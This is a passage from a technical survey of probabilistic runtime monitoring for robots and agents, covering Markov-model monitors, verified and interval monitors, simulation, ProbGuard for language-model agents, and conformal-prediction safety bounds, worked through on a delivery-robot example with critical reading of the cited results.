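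Stoller and colleagues generated 200 traces of 200 commands each. They learned a six-state hidden Markov model from half the traces and tested it on the other half, after replacing 47 per cent of the events with gaps. They then grouped the results by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share of its traces that actually satisfied the formula. The average difference was 0.02. Checking the formula on the incomplete traces as if nothing were missing gave a difference of 0.31.

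The gaps in the experiment were easier to handle than they would be in practice. Stoller and colleagues gave the monitor the position of each gap and the number of events it hid, which was always one. They also gave it the command that each hidden event belonged to, which they looked up in the complete trace. The traces came from a simulator because US export rules ruled out using the real rover software in the evaluation.

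### Choices without probabilities

The probability of 0.3 for coming too close to a person behind the corner depends on an assumption about what that person does. Suppose the probability of a violation is 0.1 if the person waits and 0.9 if the person steps out. Then 0.3 is correct if a quarter of people step out. An engineer who has no data on this can leave the choice open in the model and calculate the risk for the worse case. This gives 0.0116 × 0.9, or 0.0104, which is just over the limit even in dry weather.

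A model with open choices is a Markov decision process. In each state, somebody or something picks an action, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state only once the action is fixed. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, study how to monitor such a model. Their main example is an aircraft on its landing approach while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. A perception module reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but nobody has a probability for what the driver will do. The risk after a trace τ of readings is

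$$R(\tau) = \sup_{\sigma} \sum_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_\sigma(\pi \mid \tau)\; r(\pi_\downarrow),$$

where σ is a rule for making all the choices, π is a path that the system may have taken and π<sub>↓</sub> is its last state. The monitor calculates the risk for the rule that makes it highest.

Each rule leads to a different belief, and the monitor has to track all of them. Suppose a person is equally likely to be in any of *n* doorways and could have chosen to stand at the front or the back of each. If the sensor can't tell front from back, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of choices, each with its own belief. With 20 doorways, that makes more than a million beliefs. Random choices add mixtures of these beliefs, but the monitor can ignore the mixtures because the highest risk always occurs at one of the unmixed beliefs.

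Junges and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a monitor that tracks beliefs. In one family of models, dropping any of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> beliefs makes the monitor underestimate the risk after some later sequence of readings. Deleting small probabilities from a belief doesn't work either, because there is no general limit on the resulting error in the calculated risk. In their example, a belief gives probability 3/4 to one state and 1/4 to another, and only the less likely state can lead to the next reading. A monitor that had rounded the 1/4 down to zero would assign that reading a probability of zero.

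Their method computes the risk as the probability of reaching a particular state in an altered model. The monitor unrolls the model by making a copy for each reading in the trace, so that every state also carries a time. A path that disagrees with a reading returns to the start and repeats until it produces the whole trace. From the last copy, each state leads to a "violation" state with probability *r*(*s*), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The highest probability of reaching "violation" is then exactly the risk *R*(τ). A standard algorithm finds it in polynomial time, because it can choose the best action separately for each state and time without listing every combination of actions. However, the unrolled model grows with every reading.

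Junges and colleagues tested both methods on 50 random traces per model, with a limit of one second for each new reading. The table shows how many traces each method completed up to 500 readings.

| Model | States | Tracking beliefs | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, sensor with its own states | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
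| Robot avoiding another with a hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Robot avoiding another that it sees only nearby | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Tracking beliefs worked on the largest model and almost always failed on the smallest. Its success depends on how many states remain possible after a trace, and the second robot in the last row could be almost anywhere once it is out of view. The iterative version of unrolling is usually the fastest, but it has numerical trouble with improbable traces, which are often the ones an engineer cares about when monitoring safety.

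### Verifying the monitor

A small robot may lack the computing power for such calculations, and a faster approximation may fail to raise some alarms. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, do the probability calculations before deployment. Their monitor is a finite-state machine like the ones for temporal formulas, so at run time it only follows transitions.

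In their toy example, a car drives on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor can't tell ice from off-road ground. After the readings "dry, icy", the car is off the road with probability 0.1. After "dry, icy, icy", three paths are possible. One ends on ice and has probability 9/40. The other two end off the road and have a total probability of 13/40, so the risk that the car is off the road is 13/22, or 0.59. With an alarm threshold of 0.25 and traces of up to three readings, a machine that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct.

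For larger models, a learning algorithm builds the machine using two kinds of query. The first calculates from the hidden Markov model whether a particular trace is risky. The second uses a verifier to check a complete candidate machine by searching for a trace on which it misses an alarm or raises a false one. If the verifier finds such a trace, the algorithm corrects the machine and tries again.

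The verifier can prove a machine correct for a very large number of traces, up to about 10²² in one benchmark. A version that only tested proposals on up to 100,000 randomly sampled traces produced machines that missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Verification time rises steeply with trace length. For the icy road, a model with three states, checking for false alarms took at most a second for traces of 10 readings and about 21 minutes for traces of 25.

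The proof covers only the given hidden Markov model, which van der Maas and Junges assume is adequate. If they verified a monitor for the blind corner using the dry-weather detection rate, it would be provably correct for that model but would still raise no alarm in the rain.

### Intervals for uncertain probabilities

An engineer who knows only that the detection rate is between 60 and 90 per cent can put that range into the model. The monitor then reports the highest risk for any value in that range. When the detector at the corner is silent, this risk is 0.013, so the robot slows down whatever the weather.

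*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with interval hidden Markov models, in which every transition probability is a range. If all the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the interval monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor, which would calculate the exact risk from the readings and the true hidden Markov model. The interval monitor can calculate its result in polynomial time by treating the unknown probabilities as open choices and unrolling the model as Junges and colleagues do.

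The ranges come from recorded runs. Each starts almost as wide as possible, and every new batch of data moves both ends towards the observed frequency:

$$\text{new end} = \frac{n \times \text{old end} + k}{n + N}.$$

Here *N* is the number of times the system was in the state, *k* is the number of times it then made the transition, and *n* is the weight of the earlier data. If the new frequencies fall outside the current ranges, the method uses a smaller *n*, so the new data count for more.

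Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but a range may not contain the true probability after a finite amount of data. Suppose the range for the detection rate is 0.85 to 0.95, the smaller weight is 20, and the next batch comes from a rainy day on which the robot detected 30 of 50 people. The new range, 0.67 to 0.70, is closer to the rainy-day rate of 0.6 but doesn't include it.

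In the experiments, the intervals still made the monitor much more cautious. On a benchmark with two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, whereas the interval model almost never did. Most of the underestimates were small, but Skurka and colleagues showed that they can be large by building a model in which some regions are very hard to reach. The ordinary model had so little data on these regions that it rated some high-risk traces as low-risk, while the interval model's ranges there stayed wide.

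The added caution raised the false-alarm rate only modestly above that of the ideal monitor. For a model with 2,161 states, the interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary one. Both are fast enough for a robot that measures once a second.

The method fares worse when the model lacks a state that matters. For example, if the recorded runs mix dry and wet days and the model has no state for the weather, the range for the detection rate narrows around the average, which is wrong on both kinds of day. Skurka and colleagues hid some variables from the learning algorithm, and in one such test, based on the board game Snakes and Ladders, the interval monitor also underestimated many risks. The largest models were a problem too. All the monitors were far from the ideal one on a model with 10,760 states, and the experiment on a model with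 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours.

### Sampling from a model of the sensor

A monitor can also estimate a probability by simulation. Quansah and Bonnah do this in SENTIL, their tool for probabilistic signal temporal logic. It works in three stages:

1. Before deployment, SENTIL compares sensor readings with known true values and fits a model to the errors. The engineer chooses whether errors add to the true value or multiply it, and whether the fitted model is a standard distribution such as a bell curve, a mixture of bell curves or the recorded errors themselves.
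2. At run time, SENTIL uses this noise model to generate many possible true signals for each reading, and calculates the robustness of the formula on each.
3. The share of signals with positive robustness is the estimated probability that the formula holds. SENTIL adds a confidence interval to show how much the estimate could vary by chance.

Generating more signals reduces the sampling error but not errors in the noise model. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1.2 metres and the noise model, fitted in dry weather, has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The estimated probability of being at least 1 metre away is about 0.977. If rain has doubled the standard deviation, the correct value is 0.841.

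| Signals | Estimate | 95% interval | Correct value in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.966 to 0.985 | 0.841 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.977 | 0.9767 to 0.9773 | 0.841 |

The second interval is much narrower but no more accurate. Quansah and Bonnah confirmed that 95 per cent intervals contain the true probability in 95 per cent of trials, but they used artificial models whose true probabilities they knew. Their trials tested the statistics, not how well a model fits a real sensor.

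Sampling around a single reading also ignores what was likely before the reading. At the blind corner, the prior probability of 0.1 strongly affects the result. Checking a requirement about the next ten seconds also requires a model of how people move, in addition to a model of the sensor.

Quansah and Bonnah ran SENTIL with a simulated self-driving car on a 15-minute drive. One requirement was that the car have at least a 0.99 probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds. At a crowded junction, the car was within its fixed limit for straying sideways, but the estimated probability fell to 0.94 because the pedestrians' paths were uncertain. The car slowed down and left more room, and the estimate was back above 0.99 within 1.8 seconds. This shows how a probabilistic monitor can react while a car is still within a fixed limit, though a single incident can't show whether the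 0.94 estimate was accurate.

Speed matters because the monitor has to evaluate many signals between readings. Quansah and Bonnah report in their text that SENTIL checks ordinary STL formulas 14 to 31 times as fast as the monitoring tool RTAMT, but their table for the same experiment shows speed-ups of 35 to 63 times. The claimed improvement over existing tools is 10 to 1,000 times in their abstract and 10 to 10,000 times in their conclusion. SENTIL is clearly faster than RTAMT in these tests, but an engineer who needs a precise figure would need to measure it again.

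### Simulating rare events

Simulation becomes slow when violations are very rare. If the probability is one in a million, an engineer has to simulate about 10 million encounters to see ten violations. For such cases, SENTIL uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones.

For the robot, the levels could be shorter and shorter distances to a person. The simulator starts 1,000 encounters and keeps those that reach the first level. It copies them until there are 1,000 again, continues each copy with new random events, and keeps those that reach the second level, and so on. If a tenth of the encounters reach the next level each time and the sixth level is a violation, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes 6,000 partial simulations, whereas 6,000 ordinary ones would most likely produce no violations.

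Quansah and Bonnah report that splitting took 8.3 seconds for a collision with probability 10⁻⁷, compared with 4,200 seconds for ordinary simulation. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, since they ran splitting on a graphics processor and ordinary simulation on a conventional one. They also report that the lowest probability the tool resolved was 2 × 10⁻⁶, 20 times the probability in that example.

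Rare-event estimates depend heavily on the least certain parts of a model. In the Gaussian model of the robot's sensor, an error of more than 0.475 metres has a probability of about one in a million. If the standard deviation is 0.12 metres instead of 0.1, the probability is about 38 times as high. Splitting would calculate either probability efficiently, but it can't be used to determine which standard deviation is correct.

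### Learning a model of a language-model agent

Nobody can write down in advance the transition probabilities of a software agent that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from recorded runs. Its monitor, ProbGuard, predicts the probability that the agent will stay safe from its present state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold θ.

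In one of their examples, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. An engineer first picks a few statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of answers is one state of a Markov chain. ProbGuard then counts the transitions in the recorded runs. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 0.17. In the version with smoothing, the estimate is

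$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i},$$

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of observed transitions from *s<sub>i</sub>* to *s<sub>j</sub>*, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of all transitions from *s<sub>i</sub>*, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the number of transitions that the engineer considers possible from there. The extra 1 keeps a possible transition from getting probability zero just because it is missing from the data.

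A model checker calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If this is 0.86 and the required minimum θ is 0.9, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, after which the agent replans its next action. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up, which took less than 50 milliseconds for chains with up to 32 states.

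Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

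Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning is a better compromise because it cuts unsafe runs by about two thirds and keeps 80 per cent of the completed tasks. But one run in seven is still unsafe, while a requirement such as 0.99 allows at most one in a hundred.

Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to a simulated self-driving car, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They measured how early ProbGuard warned of a collision or traffic violation in seven scenarios, and how often it raised an alarm on safe drives.

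| Threshold θ | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it has little value as a prediction. The setting without false alarms raises an alarm only when the predicted probability of a violation exceeds 70 per cent. It gave more than 12 seconds' warning in three scenarios, but only 0.01 seconds in another, which is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

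ProbGuard guarantees that, given enough runs, the probability calculated from the learned chain is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the driving models need between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household models need between 530 and about 100,000, because they use smoothing and a stronger form of the guarantee. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results, as they acknowledge. An error of 0.1 would also be too large for the delivery robot, since the true probability could be 0.89 when the calculated one is 0.99. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for an accuracy of 0.1, and it gives 18,445 for 0.01.

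Even with unlimited data, the guarantee doesn't cover what the engineer's true-or-false statements leave out. In the kitchen example, suppose the limit is ten minutes, each step takes a minute, and the agent always stays away too long. The statement "the time limit has passed" is false after one minute and after nine. The limit passes in one out of every ten steps the agent spends away from the kitchen, so the learned chain gives a probability of 0.1 that it will pass in the next step. The correct probability is 0 for the first nine steps and 1 for the tenth.

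The engineer can fix this by adding statements, such as "more than five minutes have passed", but each one can double the number of states and increases the number of runs needed. The delivery robot's model would have the same problem if its only statement were "a person is within 5 metres", because the chain would assign the same risk to somebody walking towards the robot as to somebody walking away.

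## Bounding the risk of violation from recorded runs

A model that lacks a relevant state can give the wrong risk no matter how much data the engineer collects. Conformal prediction doesn't need transition probabilities. The engineer takes any method of predicting how an encounter will go, measures its errors on recorded runs, and uses them to calculate a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

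### From past errors to a bound

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, applied this idea to signal temporal logic. For the delivery robot, suppose that each recorded run is one encounter and that the monitor makes its prediction two seconds after an encounter begins. The engineer prepares the bound in four steps:

1. Set aside *K* recorded encounters that were not used to train the predictor.
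2. For each one, give the predictor the first two seconds, let it predict the remaining distances, and calculate the robustness of the result.
3. Subtract the robustness that the encounter really had. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the permitted failure probability. Call this error *C*.

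In a new encounter, the monitor calculates the predicted robustness $\hat\rho$ and subtracts *C*. The true robustness ρ then satisfies

$$P(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With 99 recorded runs and a 95 per cent target, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.5 metres and the predicted robustness is 0.8 metres, the lower bound is 0.3 metres and the monitor can declare the encounter safe. If the predicted robustness were 0.4 metres, the lower bound would be −0.1 metres and the monitor couldn't do so, even though the robot might well keep its distance.

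The formula follows from sorting the new encounter's error together with the 99 recorded ones. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The bound fails only if the new error is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5 per cent. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable, and the samples within a run can depend on each other in any way.

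A 99 per cent target needs at least 99 recorded runs. With 99 runs, the position is 99, so *C* is the largest error. With 98, the position is still 99, but there is no 99th error, so the only valid bound is infinite. In general, *K* must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for a 95 per cent target and 999 for a 99.9 per cent target. These are bare minimums, because when *C* is the largest error, a single run in which a child suddenly ran at the robot can set the bound for all the others.

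The probability statement holds even if the predictor is poor, but large prediction errors make *C* large, so the monitor rarely declares anything safe. Lindemann and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. In one test, a simulated F-16 fighter had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 recorded flights and a 95 per cent target, the bound held on 96 of 100 new flights. In another, they tested two controllers that steer a simulated car around a long bend, using 200 recorded drives for each. For the requirement to stay near the centre of the lane, the bound held on 95 of 100 new drives for each controller.

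A single bound on robustness doesn't show which part of a formula might be violated, or when. Lindemann and colleagues also give an indirect method, which puts an error bound around the predicted state at each future step and then calculates the worst robustness within those bounds. The method splits δ equally among the steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each step gets 0.05/200, which requires at least 3,999 recorded flights. The car had too few recordings for this method.

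In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) avoid splitting the allowed failure probability among the steps. They divide the prediction error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and keep only the highest ratio from each recorded run. A bound on this ratio covers all the steps at once, so 19 recorded runs are again enough for a 95 per cent target.

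### What the 95 per cent refers to

The 95 per cent is an average over two things: the new encounter and the recorded runs themselves. If many engineers each recorded 99 encounters and each calculated a bound, the bounds would hold in 95 per cent of new encounters on average. Any one engineer has a single set of recordings, which may have been unusually calm. The true coverage for a given set then varies around 95 per cent with a standard deviation of

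$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{101}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2 percentage points, provided that ties between errors have probability zero. About one set of recordings in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of encounters. With 5,680 runs, as for the F-16, the standard deviation drops to 0.3 points, so the distinction hardly matters.

With a 99 per cent target and 99 runs, a bound set at the largest recorded error has about a 14 per cent chance (0.98⁹⁹) of covering less than 98 per cent of encounters, and so of failing at least twice as often as intended. An engineer needs 299 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the largest recorded error covers at least 99 per cent of encounters. Showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent also takes 299 runs, all without a failure.

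The guarantee also covers only one prediction, made at a fixed moment. If the monitor makes a new prediction every second, each has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails during the encounter can be higher. The engineer can avoid this by recording the largest error in each run over all the moments when the monitor would have made a prediction.

### Encounters that the monitor declares safe

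An operator will mostly care about the encounters that the monitor declares safe. The 95 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to these separately. Suppose the monitor declares 100 of 1,000 encounters safe and the bound fails in 50 of the 1,000. All 50 failures could be among the 100, and each could be a violation. The overall error rate would still be the guaranteed 5 per cent, but half the encounters declared safe would end with the robot too close to somebody.

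This is an extreme case, but some concentration is likely. The monitor classifies an encounter as safe when the predicted robustness is high, and a prediction can be high because it overestimates the true robustness.

The usual check would give a perfect score to a monitor that never declares anything safe. For the F-16, Lindemann and colleagues report that in all 100 test flights, a declaration of safety implied that the flight satisfied the requirement. This implication is vacuously true of every flight that the monitor did not declare safe. For one of the car's controllers, the implication held in 99 of 100 drives, which means that the monitor declared one drive safe that violated the requirement.

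*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls the error rate among the selected cases directly. In its example, a language model answers clinical questions at a hospital, a rule-based program checks each answer, and a contract allows at most 5 per cent of the released answers to fail the check. The model attaches a confidence to each answer, and the operator releases answers whose confidence is above a threshold. For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps an e-process, the betting score from the section on continuous checking, and bets only on answers that the threshold would release. The method certifies a threshold once its score is high enough to show that the error rate is below 5 per cent, and always uses the most permissive certified threshold.

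They prove that, with high probability, the share of errors among the released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin, which shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number released. The proof assumes that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones and that failure rates change slowly. In 480 test streams from eight specialist benchmarks, their method was the only one of ten that always met the guarantee and still released answers.

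Certifying the first threshold with the paper's betting rule and δ set to 0.05 takes about 2,240 answers, even if all of them pass the threshold and none is wrong. For a limit of 1 per cent, it takes about 61,000. The method releases nothing until it has certified a threshold, so this evidence has to come from checking withheld answers. A hospital can do that because the program can check an answer that nobody has seen. But a delivery robot that stops whenever the monitor withholds approval never produces an outcome to check.

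There is also a limit that no method can get around. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies conformal risk control, which looks for a threshold on a reliability score such that the expected loss among accepted cases stays within a target α. Let μ be the expected loss if the system accepted everything, and suppose that a complete failure counts as a loss of 1. If μ is greater than α, any rule that meets the target must reject at least a share

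$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the cases. For a robot that would come too close in 5 per cent of encounters and a target of 1 per cent, the share is 0.04/0.99, or about 4 per cent. Reaching this minimum requires a score that ranks the encounters perfectly. If the score carries no information about the risk, the only rule guaranteed to meet the target is to reject everything.

The limit often matters in practice. Kotte tested 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and strict target, on tasks such as finding names in a text. The most powerful of three statistical tests could certify a threshold in only 80. On one task, a 72-billion-parameter model with an average loss μ of 0.24 would have had to decline at least 15.6 per cent of its inputs to meet a 10 per cent target. An engineer can estimate μ to find out whether a target is feasible before choosing a method.

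### Bounds from reachable sets

*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a guarantee that doesn't average over the recorded data. With confidence 1 − β over the draw of that data, the bound holds for at least a share 1 − ε of new runs. Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The monitor first uses recorded runs to calculate an ellipsoid of likely states for each future moment. Together, the ellipsoids form a tube that contains most runs. For each numerical condition in the formula, an optimiser finds the lowest and highest margins within the ellipsoid. The monitor then combines these ranges using the usual rules of signal temporal logic. The verdict is true if the resulting range of robustness lies entirely above zero, false if it lies entirely below zero, and undefined otherwise. Any run that stays in the tube has a robustness within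 this range, so the guarantee for the tube also applies to the formula.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, reach 0.85 metres within a second and then stay above it, and never move fast and spin fast at the same time. Krasowski and colleagues used 1,500 runs to build the tube and another 1,500 to test it, with β set to one in a billion. They compared this approach with a direct method that bounds the formula's robustness from the same number of runs.

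| Method | Range of robustness | Share of runs covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacSTL | 0.035 to 0.131 | at least 90.9% | 0.4 seconds |
| Direct bound on the formula | 0.063 to 0.120 | at least 97.8% | 6.6 seconds |

The direct method gives a tighter range and a stronger guarantee, but it needs new runs whenever the requirement changes, and generating them took most of its 6.6 seconds. With pacSTL, an engineer can raise the minimum height to 0.95 metres and reuse the old tube. The tube is more cautious than the figures suggest, since all 150,000 further quadrotor runs had a robustness within the range.

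Neither result reaches 99 per cent, and 1,500 test runs were too few to reach it at this level of confidence. Even if all of them had stayed in the tube, they would have supported a share of only about 98.6 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 2,060 test runs without a failure.

The second test used pacSTL as a run-time monitor for two ships approaching head-on. The formula describes a developing collision, so a positive robustness means the ship should take evasive action. A ship moves in the same way whatever its position and heading, so the monitor could calculate the tube in advance, then shift and rotate it as needed. Each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average. A cautious ship began to turn as soon as the upper end of the range was positive, while a less cautious one waited until the whole range was positive. An undefined verdict can still be useful, because the operator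 can decide in advance how to treat it.

### Requirements about camera images

All these methods need a measured quantity, such as a distance, from which the monitor can calculate a robustness, but a robot may have only a camera image. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the measured quantity with a comparison of images. A trained neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies reference images, for example of somebody standing right in front of the robot. The condition "too close" then holds when the embedding of the current image is within ε of the embedding of a reference image. The engineer can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

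Choosing ε is difficult because a distance between embeddings has no physical meaning. Kapoor and colleagues choose it using conformal prediction. For each recorded run, they take the images in which the condition truly holds and record the largest distance from the reference, which belongs to the image hardest to recognise. They sort these distances, one per run, in ascending order and set ε to the one in position (*K* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With probability at least 1 − α, the monitor then detects the condition whenever it holds in an image from a new run. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

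They set α = 0.1 and compared this threshold with one tuned to balance missed detections and false alarms. In the table, recall is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct.

| Simulated task | Recall, tuned | Recall, conformal | Precision, tuned | Precision, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches a goal | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
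| Car comes near an obstacle | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Arm grasps an object | 0.999 | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Arm places an object | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.901 | 0.926 |

Kapoor and colleagues cite the first row to present the conformal threshold as the safety-oriented choice, but in the other three rows, including the one about an obstacle, it misses more cases than the tuned threshold. The conformal method aims for 90 per cent, so it does worse where the tuned threshold already exceeds that. An engineer who wants few missed detections has to choose a smaller α and record more runs.

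The method also depends on whether the network separates the scenes that matter. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor identified the order of the steps correctly in four of five episodes and failed in the other, where different steps looked alike. If a network gave a person in a dark coat almost the same embedding as an empty pavement at night, the engineer would have to choose between missing people and constant false alarms.

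### When deployment differs from the recordings

If the robot moves to a busier district, its new encounters are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues restore it for shifts up to a known size. One way to measure this size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most ε, an error bound that holds with probability 1 − δ + ε under the old conditions holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the new ones. The engineer therefore uses the error in position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up, as the bound.

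The next table applies this to the robot with 99 recorded runs and a 95 per cent target. To show how much the bound widens, we assume the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the 95 per cent point at 0.5 metres.

| Largest shift ε | Position of the error | Typical size | Lower bound if 0.8 m is predicted | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | 19 |
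| 0.02 | 97th | 0.57 m | 0.23 m | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99th | 0.71 m | 0.09 m | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | none | unlimited | none | no number is enough |

If the shift is at least as large as the permitted failure probability, all the permitted failures could come from the new conditions alone, and no finite bound exists. For a 99 per cent target, the shift must therefore be below 0.01. If it rains in 20 per cent of the recorded encounters and 30 per cent of the new ones, the shift can be as large as 0.1.

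Total variation can also be large when conditions change only slightly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm picked up a box that started somewhere in a 20-centimetre square. In the new conditions, the square moved by 1 centimetre along both axes, which puts the total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions at almost 0.1. But the bound depends only on the shift in the prediction errors, which can never be larger than the shift in the runs and is often much smaller. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a different measure of distance, which allows for small changes that affect every run as well as large changes that affect a few.

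Zhao and colleagues tested their bound on simulated F-16 altitudes by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet, which shifted the errors by about 0.14. Of the two direct methods, only the robust one reached the target of 80 per cent coverage. With a 95 per cent target, the same small increase in noise would have left no finite bound. The indirect methods reached 80 per cent even without the robust correction because they were already too conservative.

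The engineer still has to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from each set of conditions, which was reasonable for validating the method. But an engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions would do better to calibrate on them directly. Before deployment, nobody has recorded runs from the new conditions, so the engineer has to guess ε.

A small sample from the new conditions can also be used to reweight the recorded runs. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate how much more or less probable each run is under the new conditions and weight its error accordingly. If rain becomes three times as common, each rainy run counts three times as much. This corrects for a different mix of situations, but not for a change in how the robot behaves in the same situation, for example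 because its brakes have worn.

Adjusting the threshold after every outcome can still leave losses on the accepted cases above the target. Kotte tested 16 transfers of thresholds from one dataset to another in which the average loss exceeded the target. Losses on the accepted cases exceeded the target in 14 of them, both with a fixed threshold and with an adaptive rule at each of seven settings. The adaptive rule counts a rejected case as a loss of zero, so it controls the loss per case received rather than per case accepted. The monitor that declares 100 of 1,000 encounters safe and is wrong about 50 would satisfy the rule. A monitor based on betting was correct to certify none of the 16 transfers.

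A monitor can itself cause a shift. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a safety override takes over when the lowest robustness within the widened error bounds is negative. If the recorded runs contain no overrides, the errors measured on them show the predictor's accuracy only until the override acts.

### Recorded runs or an explicit model

A Markov model needs the right states, transition probabilities and sensor error rates. Conformal prediction needs none of these, but it assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and it needs the true outcome of every recorded run. A wrong transition probability gives a wrong risk with no warning, while a bad predictor only makes the conformal bound wide. But a model can distinguish situations that a conformal bound treats alike. At the blind corner, a model with the correct detection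 rates gives a higher risk in rain than in dry weather. A single *C* from a mix of wet and dry runs is typically too small in rain and larger than necessary in dry weather. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing each error by the error size predicted for that situation, so that the bound widens where the predictor is usually less accurate, though the guarantee still holds only on average over all situations.

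A model also has an advantage for very rare events. A conformal bound that may fail once in a million runs needs at least 999,999 recordings, and no robot company will have that many comparable recordings of a new design. Multilevel splitting needed only a few thousand partial simulations to estimate a probability of that size, though the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

Engineers can combine model checking with conformal prediction. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) starts from a model checker that is too slow to use at run time, trains a faster neural network to imitate its answers, and uses conformal prediction to bound the network's errors. However, the recorded answers treated as true come from the model checker, so if its model contains the dry-weather detection rate, the conformal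 bound will reproduce the wrong risk in the rain.

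## Checking the probabilities that the system itself reports

Some requirements, such as "enter a blind corner only if the probability of a person there is below 0.05", refer to a probability that the robot's own software calculates. An engineer has to check whether the robot obeyed the rule and, separately, whether the probability was right.

Checking the rule is easy. If *p* is the reported probability, the requirement is the ordinary formula

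$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{enter} \rightarrow p < 0.05),$$

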